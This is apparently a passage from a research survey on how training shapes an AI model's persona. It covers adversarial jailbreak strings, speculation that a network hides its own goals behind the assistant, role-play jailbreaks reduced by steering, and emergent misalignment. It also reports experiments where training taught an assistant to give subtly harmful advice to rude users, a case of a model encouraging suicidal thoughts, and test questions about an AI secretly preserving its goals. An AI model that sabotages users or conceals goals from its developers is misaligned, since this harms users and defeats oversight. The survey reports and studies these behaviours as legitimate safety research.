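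Adversarial strings are harder to explain in terms of character. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. We would not expect reading such text to make a cautious person reckless. Marks and colleagues reply that these strings exploit a fault in the network and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant.

Part of this reply is testable. The procedure searches for strings that make the response open with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". After such an opening, the most plausible author is someone willing to help, so the network continues as that person would. "Certainly" made an effusive labeller more likely in the same way. But the character doesn't explain why a jumble of symbols produces the opening. And if supporters can attribute any strange behaviour to poor acting, very little could count against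 the persona selection model. They would need to predict beforehand which failures come from the character and which from the network.

### Goals outside the persona

The more serious question is whether anything besides the Assistant pursues goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much agency the network itself has. By agency they roughly mean preferring some outcomes and acting to bring them about.

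One extreme view is that the network is a "shoggoth", a tentacled creature from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the network has its own goals, which may be incomprehensible, and it could stop acting as the Assistant. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system running a simulation. The Assistant in that simulation may have goals, but the network itself has none.

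The "router" view lies in between. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of the characters wanted to. Such a mechanism would probably be simple, and its goal would be easy to guess from the training.

Another character could also be playing the Assistant, and it might distort the role for its own purposes, as an actor playing Hamlet might slip in a plea for higher actors' pay. Or the network might be generating a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt. The Assistant would be sincere at the start, so studying its intentions then would give no warning.

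One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. The researchers wrote a user message proposing a coin toss in which the assistant would solve a problem about dice on heads and help to poison a city's water supply on tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the network had to continue it as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant preferred, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

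A pure predictor of text should not bias the coin, so this is evidence against the strictest operating-system view. But it doesn't establish that the network has goals, because the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have learned that stories usually turn out as the Assistant would like. Other evidence counts against a strong shoggoth view. When given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat template, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the sentence as part of a computer file and continued with the file's technical settings. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly behave like base models, with no sign of a hidden agenda.

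Marks and colleagues also give a general reason to expect most agency to come from characters. Pre-training has already taught the network to simulate people who pursue goals, and post-training teaches it behaviour that such people could plausibly show. Adapting this ability is probably easier than building a new one, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Marks and colleagues are unsure how well this argument will hold as training grows. Another reason they give is that post-training may mainly draw out abilities the network already has, though this may become less true if post-training grows much larger. They didn't notice the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded considerably, but this is an impression from working with the models, and they offer no measurement to support it.

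Studying an assistant's character may not reveal every way it can mislead users. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate two people, one whose knowledge ends in 2025 and one whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the assistant to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray the better-informed person as a liar, or it might switch to the less-informed person whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is still misled even though neither character has lied.

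## Which characters the assistant resembles

If the assistant is one of many characters that a network can write, the network should process the assistant's words much as it processes the words of similar characters. Researchers can check this in open models by recording the network's internal state (a list of several thousand numbers) at each token and comparing these states between characters.

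### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared 275 roles, from lawyer and teenager to ghost and hive, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played every role under five instructions and answered the same 240 questions each time, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. The researchers dropped answers in which the model didn't take on the role. They then averaged the model's internal state halfway through its layers over all the tokens of the remaining answers, and did the same for answers the model gave as its usual self.

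The Assistant Axis is the usual assistant's average minus the average of all the roles:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_r$ is the average state for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles. As an invented example, suppose each state has only two numbers. The assistant's average state is (4, 1), a consultant's is (3, 2), a bard's is (−1, 1) and a ghost's is (−2, 0). The three roles average (0, 1), so the axis is (4, 0), and only the first number affects a character's position along it. The consultant, at 3, is close to the assistant, at 4, and the ghost, at −2, is furthest away.

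On the real axis, consultants, analysts, reviewers and evaluators lie near the assistant, and ghosts, hermits and bards lie far from it. The role of "generalist" closely resembles the assistant in all three models. But Gemma's assistant is closest to traits such as calm and methodical, while Llama's is closer to patient and diplomatic.

Subtracting the roles' average from the assistant's will always put the assistant towards one end, so the formula alone can't show that the axis matters. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the assistant. This direction was similar to the axis in every model, and the assistant lay almost at one end of it. Along the next nine directions, the assistant lay well inside the range of the roles. Resemblance to an assistant thus seems to be the main way characters differ inside the network, at least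 among these 275.

The researchers then used the axis for steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the network's state while it writes. When they told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made models harder to misuse. Prompts asking them to play a character willing to help with something harmful normally succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, and this steering lowered that rate significantly, mostly without outright refusals.

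To find out whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues computed it in the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a spiritual or religious purpose. The axis was therefore already associated with helpful people in the base models, and the researchers think post-training added other associations, such as being an AI. This is good evidence that post-training builds on existing characters, though it doesn't show that a base model contains the finished assistant.

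An assistant can also move along the axis during a conversation. When other language models played the user, the three models stayed close to their usual position while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one case, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Drift makes harm more likely, but distance from the assistant doesn't determine it. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but a model that had just played the demon gave more harmful answers than one that had just played the angel.

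Lu and colleagues could limit drift by setting a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $h$ is the current state and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is its position along the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1. If the position is above $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves the state back to $\tau$ and leaves everything else about it alone. In the invented example, a minimum of 3 would move the ghost from (−2, 0) to (3, 0). Applied to several layers at once, this cut harmful responses to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

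### Directions for single traits

A persona vector isolates one trait instead of a whole character. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure produces one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't, averages the network's internal state over each group, and subtracts:

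$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_{\text{trait}}$$

The second formula is the steering step, where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Developers can also leave the state unchanged and measure its position along the vector to see whether the trait is getting stronger during training.

Chen's team made vectors for evil, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for the tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, instructions, examples in the prompt and training data all shift a model along the same vectors. This supports the idea that fine-tuning can change a character in much the way a prompt does. Chen's team also broke the "evil" vector into smaller features, including ones for insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation, which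 respond to examples of these in pre-training text.

Wang and colleagues found their "toxic persona" feature without naming a trait in advance. They gave GPT-4o 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad examples, and ranked the sparse autoencoder's features by how much their average activity rose. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving the text coherent. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by rise in activity but had the strongest effect on misalignment.

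When this feature is strengthened, the original GPT-4o answers like a comically evil character. It recommends more illegal acts but doesn't get more facts wrong. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, and strengthening the one for satire does produce factual errors. Harmful fine-tuning thus seems to strengthen a mixture of characters that depends on the data. Training on absurdly wrong advice activates the sarcastic features more, while training on subtly wrong advice activates one for understatement. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

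In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to these features and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. But they conclude that relevant content alone isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or the phrasing of model-written text also matters.

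Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that it normally does. Marks and colleagues add that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned later. If so, the published findings would overstate how much of the assistant comes from characters learned in pre-training.

### Learning from people in stories

If a network uses the same features for the assistant as for human characters, training it on stories about people might change the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports four main experiments on this, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Language models wrote each story as a dialogue between two people, then added narration. In each training example, the user asks for a story and the assistant replies with one. The researchers then tested the models in ordinary chats unrelated to stories.

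In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In most of them, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In 100 of them (1.7%), the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice while keeping a friendly tone. After training, another model played a user with everyday problems, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. When the training data included 2,000 stories with harmful advice, the rate rose above 16%.

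Kimi showed the same pattern, but the result is harder to interpret because, even before training, it sometimes withdrew safe advice after an insult. It apparently treated the insult as a rejection of the advice, which looks more like sycophancy than revenge. GPT-4.1 almost never did this before training, and it showed a similar pattern in a second test with fixed user messages, so its results are better evidence that the stories taught sabotage.

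The second experiment used a preference that characters showed only through their behavior. In some stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but her fingers stall over the keyboard when someone mentions them. In others, the helper has the spreadsheet program open before her colleague has finished asking. The researchers removed any story whose narration stated the preference outright, then asked Kimi to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting someone. Kimi chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories in which helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories in which helpers seemed to dislike them.

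Some of this carried over to tasks that never appeared in training. The model trained on stories whose characters liked spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 36% after training on neutral stories. The opposite training lowered the figure only to 32%.

The third experiment tested which characters influence the assistant most. The researchers trained Kimi on 4,000 stories about helpful people and 4,000 about dismissive ones, giving each type its own odd habit. For example, when told not to do something, the helpful people might start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers repeated the training with the habits swapped, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant took up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When polite people asking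 for help replaced the dismissive ones, the rates were much closer, at about 30% and 20%.

The assistant learns more from characters who resemble it, which the researchers call the affinity effect. The model had also learned the dismissive characters' habit, and it switched to that habit when instructed to be dismissive. A base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, mostly behaved the same way when example dialogues in its prompt set up a helpful or dismissive speaker, so the effect doesn't depend on post-training.

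In the fourth experiment, the characters differed only in their university. The researchers wrote each story with a blank for the university's name, then filled in either an elite university, such as Stanford or MIT, or a less prestigious one, such as the University of Northern Iowa. The name appeared on cups, sweatshirts and diplomas but played no part in the plot. When a user said they were confused, GPT-4.1 showed the elite characters' habit, a stray remark about otters or octopuses, 49.6% of the time, and the other characters' habit 21.7% of the time.

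Another test replaced the habits with moral beliefs. In each story, one character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Written answers that favour future generations | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour future generations | 54.8% | 71.8% |
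| Elite characters favour people alive today | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The assistant moved towards the elite characters' view on both measures. But on the charity question, most of the change came simply from training on the stories, since the probability rose from 16.3% to 69.2% even when the universities were unrelated to belief.

It isn't clear why universities matter. The network might give more weight to prestigious sources, though *Story Imprinting* cites a study by Slocum and colleagues in which a source's credibility had little effect on models' beliefs. The assistant might resemble elite graduates by accident, because it is an expert on many technical subjects. Or representing the assistant as an elite graduate might have helped the network do well in post-training. The researchers mention that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university.

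All these stories are artificial, and real training would mix them with much other text. Simple habits persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data, but in the base model they transferred much less when the mixture resembled pre-training data.

### Do human characters fit the persona selection model?

Under the persona selection model, a training example affects the assistant through what it implies about the character who gives the response. In *Story Imprinting*, the responses are stories that the prompts ask for. Any competent assistant might write a story in which an insulted person gives bad advice, so the example is weak evidence about the assistant's own character. The odd habits are also hard to explain if fine-tuning selects a character learned in pre-training, because pre-training is unlikely to have supplied one who talks about bees whenever someone says "don't".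 *Story Imprinting* therefore argues that its results complicate the model.

They suggest that the network matches patterns in its internal state. Let $L_T(\text{story})$ be its state in a story just after a trigger $T$, such as an insult, and let $B$ be the behaviour that follows. Training teaches the first of these links, and the second appears in use:

$$L_T(\text{story}) \to B \quad \text{generalises to} \quad L_T(\text{chat}) \to B$$

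This happens more often when the two states are similar. A helpful person in a story and a helpful assistant in a chat would produce similar states, even though one is a fictional human.

A defender of the persona selection model could reply that it doesn't limit the assistant to learning from AI characters. Marks and colleagues expect the network to draw on people when it portrays the assistant, sometimes with odd results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues also accept that an assistant's character can change without examples of its own replies. For example, one model learned from written statements that an assistant called Pangolin speaks German. Stories about helpful people would shape the assistant in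 a similar but less direct way.

The defender could put this in terms of probabilities. Let $c$ be a type of character and $b$ a habit. In a conversation $x$, the chance that the assistant shows the habit is

$$P(b \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(b \mid x, c)$$

Emergent misalignment mainly changes the first factor, which type of character the assistant is. The stories would change the second, what a character of that type does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after training each type shows its own habit 60% of the time, and that the network treats the assistant as five times as likely to be helpful as dismissive. The helpful habit then appears in 50% of conversations and the dismissive one in 10%. An instruction to be dismissive shifts this ratio toward the dismissive type, so its habit becomes the more common one, as it did in the experiment.

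The formula has two adjustable numbers, so it could match any pair of rates, and its agreement with the 50% and 10% proves nothing. The reply also gives up some of the original model's predictive power, since asking who would write a story about bees doesn't suggest an assistant that talks about bees. The defender has to add that characters can acquire new habits in fine-tuning and that the assistant shares those habits if it is similar enough to the characters, which is close to what *Story Imprinting* proposes. The remaining disagreement is about whether similarity of character or of the whole context matters.

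Marks and colleagues expect the assistant to draw especially on how AIs behave, because the network learns early in post-training that the assistant is an AI. But in experiments it describes as preliminary, *Story Imprinting* found that traits didn't transfer significantly more from stories about AIs than from stories about people.

### AI characters in pre-training data

Descriptions of AI can still have a large effect when there are enough of them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only what the data contained about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For others, they added synthetic articles, textbook chapters and stories in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved either well or badly. These additions made up about 1% of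 all tokens.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI must design its successor and can either pass on its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The researchers based their synthetic documents on the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the results below come from these questions. They also tried adding the documents only in the final 1% of base-model training. They then post-trained every model the same way, with SFT on the Olmo 3 Instruct data followed by DPO.

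| What the base model read about AI | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Extra documents on bad AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Extra documents on bad AI, at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Extra documents on good AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Extra documents on good AI, at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

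The prompts told the post-trained models that they were AI assistants and the base models that they were artificial intelligences. Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest lasting benefit. Adding these synthetic documents throughout training cut the base model's misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on the other 1,503 questions, whose situations the researchers had kept out of the documents. Removing discussion of AI helped less, perhaps because a model that has never read about such dilemmas has no good example to follow.

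The documents about bad AI had a less consistent effect. When they appeared throughout training, the base model became slightly worse on the first set of questions and no worse on the second. After post-training, it was better than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The assistant was worse than the one trained on ordinary web text only when the documents were added late. Marks and colleagues cite this study as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the final assistant more malign, which is true of the late additions but not of the main experiment.

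The models were small, the team trained each version once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The documents on good AI also lowered average scores on tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues found that fiction reduced misaligned choices far less than their main documents, which concentrated on what the AI did. They added 5,219 long stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. One likely reason for the weaker effect is that the stories were mostly plot and scenery, and the AI rarely faced anything like the test questions. The stories in *Story Imprinting*, by contrast, were short, had almost no plot, and repeated the trait that the researchers later tested for.

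## Conversations written by models

Language models write many of the conversations developers use for SFT. A developer can collect answers from an existing assistant, the teacher, and train a new model, the student, to copy them. Or it can write a description of the assistant it wants and have a model produce conversations that fit it. The training step can be the same in both procedures, but the teacher's developer decides the assistant's character in the first, and whoever writes the description decides it in the second.

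### Copying a teacher's answers

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, a base model, write its own training data. They and their labmates first wrote a pool of 175 tasks, each with one worked example. In each round, a program picked eight instructions from the pool, normally six written by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. It then wrote examples for each new instruction, each with an output and, where the task needed one, an input. For tasks that sort inputs into categories, it tended to write inputs from only one category. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. The researchers therefore had it choose the category first and then write an input to match.

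A filter removed instructions that closely resembled earlier ones, leaving 52,445 instructions and 82,439 cases. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions, with one case for each. Of these instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this flawed material still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The score measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. An InstructGPT model trained on labellers' demonstrations scored 40.8. GPT-3 had generated the examples itself, so they couldn't supply knowledge it lacked. Before fine-tuning, it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and often failed to stop, so the examples probably taught it mainly to attempt the task and then stop, which incorrect outputs can teach almost as well as correct ones.

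In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used a separate model as the teacher. They showed the same 175 tasks to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the 52,000 examples that text-davinci-003 wrote. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre that published Alpaca, said the examples cost under $500. The team reported that Alpaca behaved much like its teacher in a preliminary evaluation, although it made up more facts, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*.

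LMSYS trained *Vicuna*, another LLaMA model, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so it didn't need to pay for answers. LMSYS claimed that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

A model can also write prompts for answers that people wrote. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model read web pages and write a request that each page could answer. The model then rated the pages as answers, and the best pairs were used for training. A student trained on these pairs copies the style of the people who wrote the pages.

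In recent recipes, including the one for Olmo 3 Instruct, teachers write most of the answers. Developers call this method distillation.

### Style and accuracy

Several teams in 2023 claimed that their students nearly matched ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens from ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. More conversations didn't improve the results, but a larger base model did.

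The researchers also measured how closely the students' answers matched a ChatGPT answer in style. The last column below shows how closely a second ChatGPT answer matched the first, which is roughly the closest an imitating model could get.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | Student after 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
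| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT did | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one case, the researchers asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. The student's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer such an answer.

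Training a model to imitate a stronger one can work better when the examples target a narrow task. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31 and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20. LLaMA's score fell to 15 after training on general ChatGPT conversations, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect this was because the conversations taught it a more conversational style. They then had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test, and LLaMA trained only on these pairs scored 27. Part of this gain may come from format, since the test requires an exact match and the answers in the pairs were only a few words long.

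The student models also became less toxic and learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. OpenAI's choices about what an assistant should refuse thus spread to models whose developers had made no such choices.

Later work on reasoning limits how far the 2023 result applies. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its R1 model, and they became much better at competition mathematics without any reinforcement learning of their own. These examples contain the working as well as the answer, so a model that copies thousands of them can learn steps that also solve new problems, whereas copying "The capital of Australia is Canberra" teaches it only one fact. Raghavendra and colleagues had similarly found that 1,000 worked maths problems improved a model's arithmetic far more than LIMA's general examples did.

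The datasets have also grown. The 2023 students learned from fewer than 100,000 examples, compared with about 2.3 million for Olmo 3 Think. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that a far larger and more varied dataset might close the gap, but doubted that this was practical. Their finding still describes what happens when a weak base model learns from a modest number of general conversations, but it does not reliably predict what a strong base model can learn from millions of worked solutions.

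### Another company's name

Some of a teacher model's answers mention who built it, and a student model trained to copy them can identify itself as another company's product. Ettinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's data to prevent this. The problem is common enough that Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* lists removing phrases such as "as an AI model built by..." as a routine part of shaping an assistant's character.

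Removing the wrong names matters because SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its data. Olmo 3 Think had 290 training examples about its own identity. Suppose, hypothetically, that the filter had missed 870 answers naming another developer, less than 0.04% of the training examples. Only a quarter of the examples that named a developer would then name the right one, so a model that treated all questions about its origin alike would fit the data best by giving the right name a quarter of the time.

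A developer can also state the model's name in every conversation. Qwen2.5's default system prompt opens with "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." This corrects the name but leaves the rest of what the student copied unchanged. A filter for names also can't remove a teacher's tastes or opinions when nothing in the text identifies them as the teacher's.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A teacher model can pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B.

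Researchers instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and think about it all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything besides numbers and separators. They used ordinary SFT to train a student, another copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. The student's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before training, and 50.4% of the time, at the best setting, after training on lists from a teacher told to love wolves. The same procedure with dolphins had no effect.

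Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, say Cloud's effect appears when teacher and student come from the same pre-trained model. A small invented network shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose its output on number lists is $a + 0.5b$, where $a$ and $b$ are parameters. A higher $b$ also makes the network favour wolves. The teacher and student have the same $a$, but the teacher's $b$ is higher by 1, so its output on numbers is higher by 0.5. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent changes both of its parameters, each in proportion to its effect on the output. It raises $a$ by 0.4 and $b$ by 0.2, which closes the gap, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's numbers, and its higher $b$ also makes it favour wolves a little more.

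For a small first step, this holds more generally. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's. If $J$ describes how the outputs on number lists respond to each parameter, and training reduces half the squared difference between the two models' outputs, then a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_1 - \theta_0 \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta^\top(\theta_1-\theta_0) \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

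To this approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher's parameters, whatever the lists are about. This isn't guaranteed for a student from a different base model, because its $b$ may have nothing to do with wolves. Even with a shared base, the guarantee is weak, since the movement can be tiny and later steps may undo it. The guarantee also requires that the teacher's preference come from a change in its parameters. In this experiment the preference came from a prompt, so the formula applies only as far as a small change in parameters could reproduce the prompt's effect.

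The signal seems to depend on a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, looked for tokens in the lists where the animal-loving teacher and the ordinary model would make different predictions. Masking those tokens out of the loss removed the effect.

How the student trains also matters. Nief and colleagues mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small addition to them:

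$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W_0$ is one of the network's original tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$ are two much smaller tables, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. The rank $r$ controls how complex the addition can be. For example, ordinary fine-tuning of a 4,000 by 4,000 table would adjust 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 would train only 64,000. Preferences passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Perhaps a network with little room to change can learn the preference behind the numbers more easily than their pattern, but the researchers don't claim to have established why.

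The result also depends on the system prompt. The student mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time when the researchers trained and tested it with a prompt naming ChatGPT, but 1% of the time or less when they tested it with Qwen's prompt instead. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on traits. But the effect was strongest and most consistent in Cloud's experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how that service trains models, so the LoRA explanation hasn't been tested there.

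The effect depends on the two models sharing a base, so it matters more when a developer uses one version of its model to write training data for another version of the same base than when one company copies another's assistant. When the base is shared, filtering the text may not remove every trait.

### Disputes over copied answers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the count is right, the three laboratories together collected over seven times as many exchanges as Olmo 3 Instruct has SFT examples.

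Anthropic's complaint is that the laboratories obtained the answers by breaking its terms of service and using Claude from regions where it isn't offered. In the same statement, Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and common method, which leading companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. The allegations are one company's claims about its competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places them in a years-long debate about where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

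Small academic projects raised the same question in 2023, when Alpaca was trained on outputs from OpenAI's model. Gudibande and colleagues asked whether open-source developers should keep making progress by "stealing" what companies had built. They predicted that a company with a much stronger base model would be hard to copy, while one that relied on its own fine-tuning data and a widely available base model would be easier. Reasoning distillation weakens the first half of this prediction, because training on a stronger model's written solutions can pass on some of its ability.

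### Training a prompt into the model

A developer who starts from a description needs a way to make the model follow it without having to include it in every conversation. Askell and colleagues' context distillation, which they first used with their prompt of fourteen conversations, does this with two copies of the same model. One copy keeps its original parameters $\theta_0$ and reads the description $C$ followed by the user's prompt $x$. The other copy, with parameters $\theta$, reads only the user's prompt. Training makes the second copy's probabilities match the first's:

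$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid C, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of a reply to the question about freezing cooked rice, with and without a description of an assistant who answers directly. The last column is the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score, which equals the probability without the description minus the probability with it.

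| First token | Without the description | With the description | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| "It" | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| "Can" | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| "No" | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The divergence starts at 0.61 and falls to zero once the second copy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 without being given the description. A labeller's demonstration would have pushed the probability of "Yes" towards 1, because it shows only one choice. The first copy supplies all its probabilities, so the second copy also learns how likely the alternatives are.

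A version that takes less compute needs only text. The developer has the model write replies with the description in its prompt, deletes the description, and trains on the remaining text with ordinary SFT. Averaged over many replies, the loss is the divergence plus a constant, so both versions have the same best solution. This is almost the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the developer removes the description before training so that the model will show the behaviour without it.

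*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) uses written principles to guide data from an extended form of Self-Instruct, in which a base model writes instructions on many topics, including adversarial ones.

### Character training

Companies use the term character training for post-training that gives an assistant particular traits, values and manners. Lambert describes it as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. He quotes one of the few public accounts, an interview with Amanda Askell of Anthropic. She wrote descriptions of the traits Claude should have. The model then produced questions users might ask about each trait, answered them, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the trait. She compared the process to Claude training its own character, with no human data.

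Maiya and colleagues published the first open version. They wrote a constitution of about ten statements for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. The statements are in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on each persona, starting from versions already trained as assistants.

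In the first stage, a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts in character, with the constitution included in its prompt. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the student to make the teacher's answers more likely and its own less likely. Some prompts came from LIMA. Others dealt with the traits in the constitution, and the researchers wrote a few of these by hand and had another model write more.

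In the second stage, the student wrote about itself. It gave 1,000 responses to each of ten requests, such as one for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides with the same personality. The researchers then used SFT on all 12,000 texts. The relaxed version of Llama explained its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two sarcastic models had a detailed discussion about watching paint dry. Neither detail was in the constitution. The researchers wanted the model to fill in such details itself, since the constitution's ten sentences leave most of a character undecided.

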